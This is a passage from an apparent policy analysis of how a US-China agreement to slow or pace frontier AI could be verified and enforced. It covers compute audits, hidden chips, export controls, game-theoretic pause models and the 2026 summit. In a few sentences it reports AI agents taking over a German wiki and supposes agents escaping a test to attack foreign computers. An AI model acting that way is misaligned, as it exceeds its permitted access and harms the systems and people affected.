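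Finding a better method can take very little compute. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed around half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 operations. The 100,000-chip site could perform that many operations in 25 seconds, so no compute audit would detect them. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce agreements through hardware, leaves open whether consumer graphics chips could be enough for a violation, without specialised AI chips.

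But researchers' need for compute could help inspectors. Many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more compute to test them. A secret project might want to try its discoveries in large data centres that inspectors already monitor. If every training job there had to pass a code review, inspectors could look for undeclared methods. The project could still make discoveries, but they would be much harder to exploit.

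The number of people who can advance frontier AI research is also small, and Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate. Inspectors could interview them, work permanently inside the main companies and have software review the companies' code. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would reduce the effort people put into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on people believing that governments would catch and punish offenders.

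Automating research makes these estimates less reliable. Human researchers may fear prison or report a crime, but a copied AI system might do neither and is much easier to hide. Governments could more readily monitor everything an AI system does, because people object less to that than to watching a person. They could search what models read and write for forbidden research, but only on chips they had found. Scher argues that once AI can do the research, a secret project needs compute but no longer needs human experts, and he considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

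He lists 28 possible measures and rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective against secret projects. For declared companies, he prefers automated reviews of code and of what models are doing. He also suggests inspections at short notice, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at any site in a member country. No member has ever requested such an inspection, so even a strong legal right to inspect may be hard to use.

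### Why a pace is harder to verify than a stop

Under a ban on large training runs, inspectors have the fairly simple task of determining whether any group of chips could have performed a run above the limit. They can sometimes do this without knowing what the chips did. If the limit were 10^27 operations, the site in the example couldn't have reached it in 90 days even if every declaration were false. If the limit were 10^26, the unexplained operations would be just enough for a violation, but slow connections between small groups of chips might still make one impossible.

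Under a limit on pace, inspectors have to establish how much better each model is than the last, because finding a large training run does not show whether the limit was broken.

Suppose two countries agree to halve the pace of progress and try to do it by limiting training compute. In Ho and colleagues' units, capabilities had been rising by about 0.55 a year, so the new limit is 0.275. But methods alone add about 0.297. To stay within the limit, the countries would have to change the size of their largest training runs each year by a factor of:

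exp((0.275 − 0.297) / 0.168) ≈ 0.88

The runs would have to shrink by about 12% a year, or about 85% if AI doubled the rate at which methods improve. So inspectors would need to know how fast the other country's methods were improving, which is one of the things it would most want to keep secret. A ban on large runs also requires a forecast of how methods will improve, to set the limit, but inspectors don't need that forecast to check compliance.

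Tests measure progress directly, but a developer could withhold its best model or make it do badly. Scher points out that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that researchers can't reliably predict capabilities from the compute, data and methods that went into it. An unexpected gain is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation. Any clear gain during a stop is suspicious, but under a speed limit models are supposed to get better. Inspectors would then have to decide whether models are improving too quickly, after the extra progress has already happened.

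A speed limit also makes whistleblowing less useful. An engineer who helps train a new frontier model during a stop can tell that something is wrong, but under a speed limit the same work may be legal, and the engineer may not know whether their country as a whole is exceeding the limit.

Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would be easier to verify, because it is in effect a temporary ban on using one model for one purpose. Inspectors could re-run a random sample of a company's declared AI work to check which model had done it. To use the new model secretly on a large scale, the company would have to forge its records of that work or hide the compute. It could still use the model on a small scale within the margin of error, or delay the start of the wait by not declaring the model.

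### What could start now, and what it would reveal

Most of the checks that could begin soon rely on people and physical access. Scher and Thiergart estimated how long various methods would take to develop, assuming strong political support:

| Method | Estimated time until ready |
|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year |
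| Comparing power patterns, with brief access to code | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years |
| Proving that the tested model is the one in use | 1 to 4 years |
| Re-running parts of a training job | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure devices that monitor or restrict what chips do | 2 to 5 years |

Verification methods that need years of development will be ready only if someone does the work. The largest specific grants that Baker and colleagues mention were $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025, far less than the chips cost. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed counting operations on the chip, proof of training and hardware off-switches as needing research and development. It classed physical inspection and power monitoring as ready to use.

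Researchers have since made some early progress on the devices, which would have to withstand a hostile government. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a network tap that rival governments could both trust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current that NVIDIA chips draw, including cases where someone hid training inside work declared as serving users.

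Governments could start sooner, without such equipment, by giving inspectors more access. An inspector who can read all the code on a cluster can tell what the cluster is doing without a special chip. But the code may reveal how to build a better model, and Scher and Thiergart think it could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Companies are already reluctant to share far less information than that, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment showed, and an agreement with China would involve inspectors from a rival state.

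A data centre under joint control could reduce the risk that inspections leak secrets. Inspectors would operate the machines, while the inspected country guarded the building and controlled what information left it. The machines might output only a yes or no for each question about compliance. A thousand such answers contain at most 125 bytes, while a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes. Such short answers would protect the model very well but research ideas less well, because a valuable idea may take only a few sentences to explain. A limit on pace would therefore be harder to verify confidentially than a ban on large training runs, since inspectors would need to learn more about methods.

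Military secrecy is another obstacle. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing the military sites. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so rivals can sometimes accept such disclosure. But armed forces will want to use AI with classified data, and they may insist on exempting some chips. At the speeds in the example, 33,000 exempt chips could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough to train a frontier model.

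Shih, Song and colleagues argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could widen the range of AI risks on which the two countries can cooperate. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). One government can use such a channel to tell the other about an accident, but inspectors would need access to the data centres to check the account.

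## How an agreement could be enforced and how long it could last

Catching a government in a breach achieves little if the others catch it too late or have no response that it fears. Enforcement also gets harder as an agreement ages, because better methods and a growing stock of chips make cheating easier.

### The job that fails first

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten start from the principle that any stock of compute large enough to break an agreement must be under control. Enforcers would therefore have to stop anyone from acquiring new chips outside the control system, find existing chips already outside it, and prevent forbidden work on the chips inside it.

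A policy may do one of these jobs well when a violation takes 100,000 chips but fail when it takes only 100. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point" and express it as a number of operations or an equivalent measure, such as the size of a site.

They expect control over new chips to remain effective. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the memory used with them, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Governments could track every chip from the factory and, if that failed, halt production. Control over monitored chips should also last, because inspectors can check each one and, as a last resort, the operator can cut the building's power.

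That last resort is weak if the government itself is cheating, because the government also controls the power switch. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country enforces the rules at home, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check on each other.

Finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement that fails first. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The estimate that detection fails below about 10,000 chips comes from a single test, in which software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but if a government disguised a site, nobody could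 confidently rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### How the target shrinks

Suppose an agreement forbids anyone to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as at the site in the compute audit, does about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. A run of that length therefore needs:

10^26 / (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 chips

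If methods improve sixfold a year, a run that reaches the same capability falls below the 10,000-chip breaking point after about seven months. It needs about 4,800 chips after one year and 800 after two, by which time the site would look like an ordinary commercial building. Many more people could also own enough chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million AI chips may have no traceable owner. That is enough for about 35 such runs at first and 1,250 two years later.

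A patient government wouldn't even have to wait for better methods. It could use 10,000 chips for 290 days instead of 29,000 for 100.

The run would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about a year at the lowest estimate of yearly improvement, threefold, and after about three months at the highest, sixtyfold. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

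The time such restrictions would gain is very uncertain. If research effort fell to a tenth of its former level, the high end of Scher's guess, progress might slow in proportion. But if the remaining researchers pursued the best ideas, progress might slow only to about a third of its former rate (the square root of a tenth).

| Years into the agreement | Chips needed with no research limits | Progress falls to a third | Progress falls to a tenth |
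|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 4,800 | 16,000 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 9,300 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,700 | 12,000 |

The run would then stay above the breaking point for between two and six years instead of seven months. Research limits therefore affect how long an agreement lasts more than moderate improvements in satellite surveillance do.

The limit on compute might itself slow the decline, since some improvements help mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two such innovations could account for most of the progress in methods between 2017 and 2023. But Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, thinks caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, because researchers developed about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with little compute.

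These findings are compatible, because an idea can take little compute to discover and still help mainly in large runs. A secret project with 800 chips might then gain less from new methods than the sixfold trend implies. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Another discovery of that size would cut the number of chips needed from 29,000 to about 4,000 at once.

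A stricter limit leaves more room for such surprises. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a monitored building. At sixfold a year, it would take a little over four years before 16 chips could do the example run in 100 days. But a run of 10^24 operations needs only about 290 chips for 100 days, so satellites probably wouldn't find it. The agreement would have to rely on tracking chips and on informants.

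All of this concerns training, but a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and the largest open models are files of about a terabyte. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. A compute limit therefore has to take effect before the model it is meant to prevent has been trained. This is a particular problem for pacing, because a government that later broke the agreement could use each new model that companies had trained legally.

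### Why a paused leader stays ahead for longer

A government that can detect cheating still has to decide whether an agreement is worth what it would give up. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The two countries would make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Gan (2026) built a mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock* to work out when two rivals would keep to such a pause.

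One country leads and the other follows six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. In the simplest version, its monthly progress is:

a + δG

Here a is its own research, G is the gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower covers 16.7 units a month, 3.4 through its own research and 13.3 through diffusion. At that speed it would close the gap in six months. But if the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it. Once the gap is 50 units, diffusion adds only about 6.6 a month, and near the end the follower is almost down to its own 3.4. The time it takes to catch up is:

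T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ ≈ 12 months

The leader can therefore stop for about twice the length of its six-month lead. If the same ratio held for Moonshot's lag of four and a half months, a complete American stop could last about nine months before Moonshot caught up.

But the 12 months rests on the AI Futures Project's judgements of both the lead and the catch-up time, and Gan chose the rate of diffusion to fit them. In the full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured the real share, and if it were zero, the extra time would disappear.

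In the full model, slowing down alone could also be dangerous. One of the rules Gan tested resembles Amodei's compulsory wait, because it makes researchers use an older AI model. With the follower still racing, the rule raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 87%. It slowed the leader most near the end, when AI models were most dangerous, and let a less careful follower catch up.

That result depends on the questionable assumption that the first country to finish makes the world safe from both countries' AI. If each country remains dangerous until it finishes, the same rule lowers the risk only from 99% to 97%. All these percentages also assume a very pessimistic scenario, in which full-speed development in one country carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

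### When both countries would keep to a pause

For the agreement, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Without inspections, this is the same prisoner's dilemma that two AI companies face.

If inspectors find the breakout in time, the other country resumes development and both countries get a payoff of 1. If the chance of that is p, breaking out is worth an average of 3.2 − 2.2p, which is no better than complying once p reaches about 32%. So inspectors can deter breakouts without catching most of them. But at that level 68% of breakouts would succeed, and a reckless government might try one anyway.

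Monitoring also costs money. At the start of the pause, each country has 12 months to respond to a breakout, and monitoring that gives it a 32% chance of detecting one in that time costs 0.86. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so the agreement is worth having. In general, cooperation is possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating.

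That condition gets harder to meet as the pause goes on. Both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Compute therefore quadruples every year, which only doubles the speed of research. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later can close it faster. Inspectors have to find such a programme sooner, which costs more.

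| Month of the pause | Months to respond | Cost of the monitoring needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost of enough monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the time to respond has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay that cost.

The two sides could make the agreement last longer by also doing the same amount of safety research and verifying it. A pause would then be safer and therefore worth more, so cooperation could last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8. By then, so little of the model's 36-month pause would remain that development would resume on schedule before a side that cheated could catch up. Doubling the cost of monitoring would rule out an agreement from the start.

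These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values behind the payoffs, and other reasonable choices change the result a great deal:

- If the time available to answer a breakout by the leader also shrinks, cooperation ends at month 12.4 (assuming the leader needs 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage).
- If the follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't rely on diffusion, it catches up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost no agreement is possible.
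- If what matters is which country finishes first, a breakout by the follower isn't decisive at all. The leader still wins in the main scenario, even if it waits the full 36 months before resuming.

The model also keeps the cost of monitoring constant for a given chance of detection. That is optimistic if forbidden training needs fewer chips every year, because inspectors would have to look for smaller sites. The model's pause begins at an earlier stage than Plan A's, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering.

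The mechanism in Gan's model is more convincing than the dates. In that model, the time to respond would stop shrinking if the agreement also stopped the growth of compute. A pacing agreement would probably shorten that time, because models would keep improving legally and better models also speed up secret research.

### What could follow a breach

The threat in Gan's model is to resume development. A government needs nobody's permission to do this, but cooperation ends sooner if the restart would be slow. A one-month delay before the other country restarts moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. OpenAI restarted training after an eleven-day pause, but after a two-year pause a country might have to reassemble its research teams before restarting.

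The threat to race also has to be believable. In the main example, a country that discovers a breakout does better by racing (a payoff of 1) than by waiting (0.6). But if its leaders think a race would carry an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in the pessimistic scenario, they would rather wait. The other government can work this out, so no amount of monitoring will deter it. The threat would become credible only after about six months of safety research had made racing survivable enough. The governments most afraid of a race are the most likely to want a pause, but their threats to end it are the least credible.

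Sanctions don't have this problem, because they don't make AI more dangerous, but they are slow. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does set tight deadlines for the early stages. An accused country has to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to send them. But that decision requires consensus on a council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Both can also veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. Even against weaker countries, sanctions have a mixed record. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 and obtained relief from most UN sanctions, but North Korea kept its programme despite sanctions.

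One way to cut off chips is to stop selling new ones. This is credible if governments control the supply, but the offender would keep the chips it already had. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a stand-in for chip controls, lengthens the catch-up time by only 1.3 months. Halving diffusion, a stand-in for better protection of the leader's methods, lengthens it by 2.9 months, partly because diffusion accounts for so much of the follower's progress in the model.

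Governments could also switch off chips that are already running. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, and licences that several governments would have to keep renewing. This would be by far the fastest response, but it wouldn't reach hidden chips, and the secure hardware it needs doesn't exist yet. A permanent shutdown would do so much economic damage that a government might hesitate to order one over an ambiguous breach. Refusing to renew a licence is easier to reverse, so it is probably a more credible threat.

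Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that such switches won't be available, so the main penalty for a great power that cheated would be damage to its reputation. That is a weak basis for enforcement, since Anthropic risked much the same penalty and still dropped its promise to pause.

| Response | How soon it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resume development | Weeks, if staff and chips are ready | Restarts a race that the country may fear more than the breach |
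| Sanctions | Months to years | A great power can block or endure them |
| Stop chip sales | Months to years | Existing chips keep working |
| Switch off chips | Almost immediately, once the hardware exists | Doesn't reach hidden chips |
| Sabotage or attack | Days to months | Could start a war |

The draft treaty would permit sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Unlike China and the United States, neither Iran nor Iraq could respond with nuclear weapons. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the agreement. That may be true of enforcement against a small country outside the agreement,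 but it is much less plausible between China and the United States, which would have to lead it.

### Leaving, renewing and waiting too long

Nuclear arms control gave governments more time to deal with cheating than an AI agreement would. When American officials considered how to verify START, the 1991 treaty that cut Soviet and American strategic arms, they asked whether they could collect the information, whether the cheating would matter strategically, and whether they could respond in time. Each side kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. A single hidden data centre could matter far more if it produced a decisive lead in AI.

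The nuclear treaties also show that a legal duty to stay in a treaty rarely stops a government that is determined to leave. START and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let a country leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" threatened its "supreme interests". The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor to START, without formally withdrawing.

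Exit clauses can at least give the other parties some warning. START required six months' notice and New START required three. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. This makes sense for a country that would have to build a data centre first, but a country that already has the chips could start training as soon as its notice expired.

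The draft treaty requires a country that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its AI chips. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for making a country give up its chips, and one that wants to leave to build better AI has little reason to comply. They also considered destroying chips and chip factories before any country leaves. A breakout might then take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services that run on those chips, and Scher and colleagues chose monitoring instead.

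The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join and stay by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it. The draft AI treaty would similarly allow members to sell AI chips only to one another. But the ozone treaties are a poor guide to timing. Governments began in 1985 with a convention that committed them to research and set no binding limits. Finke argues that this was workable because ozone loss was slow and fairly steady. For AI, he would impose limits from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

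He proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out those conditions. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A fixed term lets companies spend the last year preparing to race. But in Gan's model, it also means that secretly breaking the limits shortly before the scheduled restart gains nothing.

Five years is a long time for an agreement that limits only compute, as Finke's does. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, the example run would need four chips by the end of the five years. Shorter terms would let governments adjust the rules, but renewing an agreement wouldn't restore the time they had lost, because the chips and methods accumulated during one term would carry over to the next.

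## What the United States, China and other states want

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had committed to slowing AI development.

In November, Amodei wrote that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to certain countries. He hopes both policies will allow more time for safety work, but each could make the other harder to carry out.

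### A lead to spend on caution

Amodei thinks American companies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In his September essay, quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), he wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and take risks that the American companies were trying to prevent. Even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

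To protect the lead, he would end sales to China of AI chips and the equipment to make them. He would also improve security at AI companies and crack down on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

Amodei explained the reasoning in early 2025, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. A country can stay ahead by going faster or by holding its rival back, and going faster leaves less time to be careful. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its models safe and still be ahead, but if the two countries were level, neither could take that time without the risk of falling behind. He admitted that the approach "may be futile".

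In that example, the United States gives up a quarter of its lead. Based on Moonshot's lag in the summer of 2026, that would have been about five weeks. By September, Amodei was willing to give up as much as the whole lead, but even that was less than half of the year he hoped to gain.

Amodei has consistently favored controls on chips. He told the Senate in 2023 that controlling the supply would allow the United States to be strict with its own companies. In June 2025 his colleague Jack Clark (2025) asked Congress to strengthen the controls and extend them to certain model weights, the files that make up a trained model. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared letting China have cutting-edge chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as TBPN Digest (2026) reported. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that democracies already had a substantial lead in compute and mainly had to avoid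 "squandering our advantage".

His view of cooperation has changed more. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that one law could bind all American companies, but that the United States and China were in "Hobbesian international anarchy" and would race by default. He was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation but thought governments should try it, because treaties might make things 10% safer. He said that only truly compelling evidence of danger could persuade two superpowers to pause, and that producing it should be the "number one task" of people who wanted a pause. By September 2026 he thought the evidence was strong enough for American companies to slow down, but he still didn't claim that it would persuade China.

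### How large a lead export controls can create

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nearly four years later, the best Chinese model was four to five months behind the best American one. The gap could have been smaller without the controls.

Chinese executives thought the controls hurt. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. In May 2025, Wang Qi, a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business, said tighter controls would widen the gap with America in the short term.

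The controls also had a loophole. The 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia designed the H800 with slower connections and sold it to China until the government closed the loophole in 2023. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had noticed early on that developers could train models despite the slower connections. His remark suggests that Scher and Thiergart's proposal to restrict training by slowing the connections between groups of chips could have the same weakness, although their limit would be much tighter.

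Smuggling also weakens American export controls. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited recent news of smuggling and loopholes as a sign that vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology had got past the controls. American policy has also wavered. The government restricted sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

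Ho and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of how strict the controls would have to be. Suppose Chinese developers had equally good methods and lacked only compute for training. Capabilities rise by 0.55 units a year, and compute contributes 0.168 times its natural logarithm, so a lead of t years requires a compute advantage of:

exp(0.55t / 0.168)

| American lead | Compute advantage needed |
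|---|---|
| 4.5 months | about 3 times |
| 1 year | about 26 times |
| 2 years | about 700 times |

On these assumptions, export controls alone could plausibly add a few months to the lead but are very unlikely to create the two-year lead in Amodei's example. The formula probably understates their effect, because a developer short of chips also runs fewer experiments and finds better methods more slowly. The effect should grow as AI does more of the research, since that AI needs chips to run on. But a follower can copy methods, which is why Amodei also wants better security and less distillation.

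Export controls are also better at limiting a whole industry than at stopping a single training run. Amodei told ChinaTalk that they could keep a Chinese company from getting a million chips but weren't designed to stop it from getting a few tens of thousands. DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips of various kinds. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, so by his account a Chinese company could probably get enough chips for such a run despite the controls.

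Congress has considered bills that would tighten the export controls Amodei defends. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to put a location check in advanced chips and to report any found in the wrong place. The GAIN AI Act, also from 2025, would make chip sellers offer their products to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Unlike anything the two governments agreed to in 2026, these rules would be legally binding if enacted. But they would limit only what other countries can buy, and the GAIN AI Act might speed up American AI companies by giving them first access to chips.

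### Whether the controls help or hinder a deal

Shultz thinks Amodei's approach is self-defeating because it inflames relations with China, the country America most needs to work with on catastrophic risks. He points out that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. He also objects to the claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks, given how many of their models had misbehaved that summer. This last objection is the stronger one, because after the attack on Hugging Face it's hard to argue that an American lead is safe merely because American companies are careful.

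Distillation may also be a safety concern, though Shultz calls it purely commercial. If copying a model's outputs lets a follower close the gap faster, the leader has less time to spend on safety.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he complains that Amodei never defines a lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers, and a small advantage on a benchmark doesn't necessarily make anyone's drones better. The missing definition is a problem for Amodei's rule as well as his rhetoric, because if the permitted slowdown equals the lead, someone has to measure the lead. It could be four months for models and longer or shorter for cyberattacks or weapons.

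Bauschard also worries about what China would do if it fell far behind. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. A large American lead might look to China like a "closing window". This is a serious objection to Amodei's plan if the controls work very well. A lead of a few months would probably be less dangerous, but it would also leave less time for caution.

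The two-developer game shows how the aims conflict. Suppose inspectors could enforce a deal perfectly, so that each country gets 3 points from pacing together and 1 from racing. If the deal would keep China in second place, and China counts that as a loss of c points, it gains from the deal only if c is less than 2. Strict chip controls make c larger, because China would be agreeing to stay behind with worse chips.

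The United States could make c smaller by offering to relax the controls. It could also try to lower the value China places on a race. If Chinese leaders came to value a race at 0 instead of 1, they would accept a loss of up to 3 points. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, takes the second approach, arguing that China needs to be made "properly scared". That fits Amodei's long-standing view that evidence of danger is what could change things. Such evidence would be more persuasive if it came from tests that Chinese researchers could repeat, because China has reason to distrust warnings from an American company that wants to keep chips from it.

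Export controls could make an agreement easier to verify in some ways and harder in others. Chips that report their location to prevent smuggling could also help inspectors find data centres. But a government won't want to declare smuggled chips. Controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, whose output would be harder for other countries to track than chips from TSMC. In 2025 Amodei thought China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but that this would be too late to matter because the critical period would be between 2026 and 2030. A long slowdown would weaken that argument by giving Chinese chip makers more time.

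The Toda Peace Institute objects to the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in June. It argues that rules on risks such as biological weapons designed with a frontier model have to extend beyond a closed group of countries, because such a weapon would threaten people everywhere. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever builds human-level AI first wins, and argues that this belief has shaped American export controls.

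The two aims can be reconciled if China can negotiate its way out of the controls. In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, for example, access to chips is a reward for joining. Similarly, Amodei would eventually admit any country that met his coalition's standards. But he hasn't said what China could do to have the controls relaxed. Until he does, he is asking China to accept limits on its AI while the United States keeps trying to slow it down anyway. It makes sense to keep the controls during negotiations, since lifting them early would give away one of the few things the United States has to offer. But "holding the line" whatever China agreed to would waste that leverage.

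### The summit and the incident channel

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. Their officials had discussed AI the previous weekend. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid, in-depth and constructive.

According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, while Chinese state-backed media had accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help America win. Each side was imagining a different policy, and neither policy was an agreement that both countries would have to keep. Trump had in mind America slowing down alone, while the Chinese critics had in mind America using safety as a reason to hold China back. A joint slowdown could hardly put each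 country at a disadvantage to the other.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists two commitments from the summit: a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House as saying that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese State Council published almost the same text as the White House, except that it still called the technology AI.

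Neither commitment limits what anyone may build. Before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that their interests would not always coincide. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

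The channel could still keep an accident from escalating. If AI agents escaped from an American test and attacked Chinese computers, China might mistake the accident for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning through the channel could stop it from retaliating. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) treat the channel as a way to reduce this kind of risk and want the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

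It is hard to judge how well the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements didn't reveal who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz had found in September that nobody had explained which incidents would count. A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, and OpenAI had kept quiet about its agents' takeover of a German wiki, so the disclosure rules in Amodei's proposed law would make the channel more useful.

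The dialogue is more promising than the channel for coordinating the pace of AI progress. If American and Chinese experts learned to test models in the same way, they would have a common measure of capabilities, which any limit on pace would need. They might also come to agree about the danger.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the summit, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that companies building frontier models should have:

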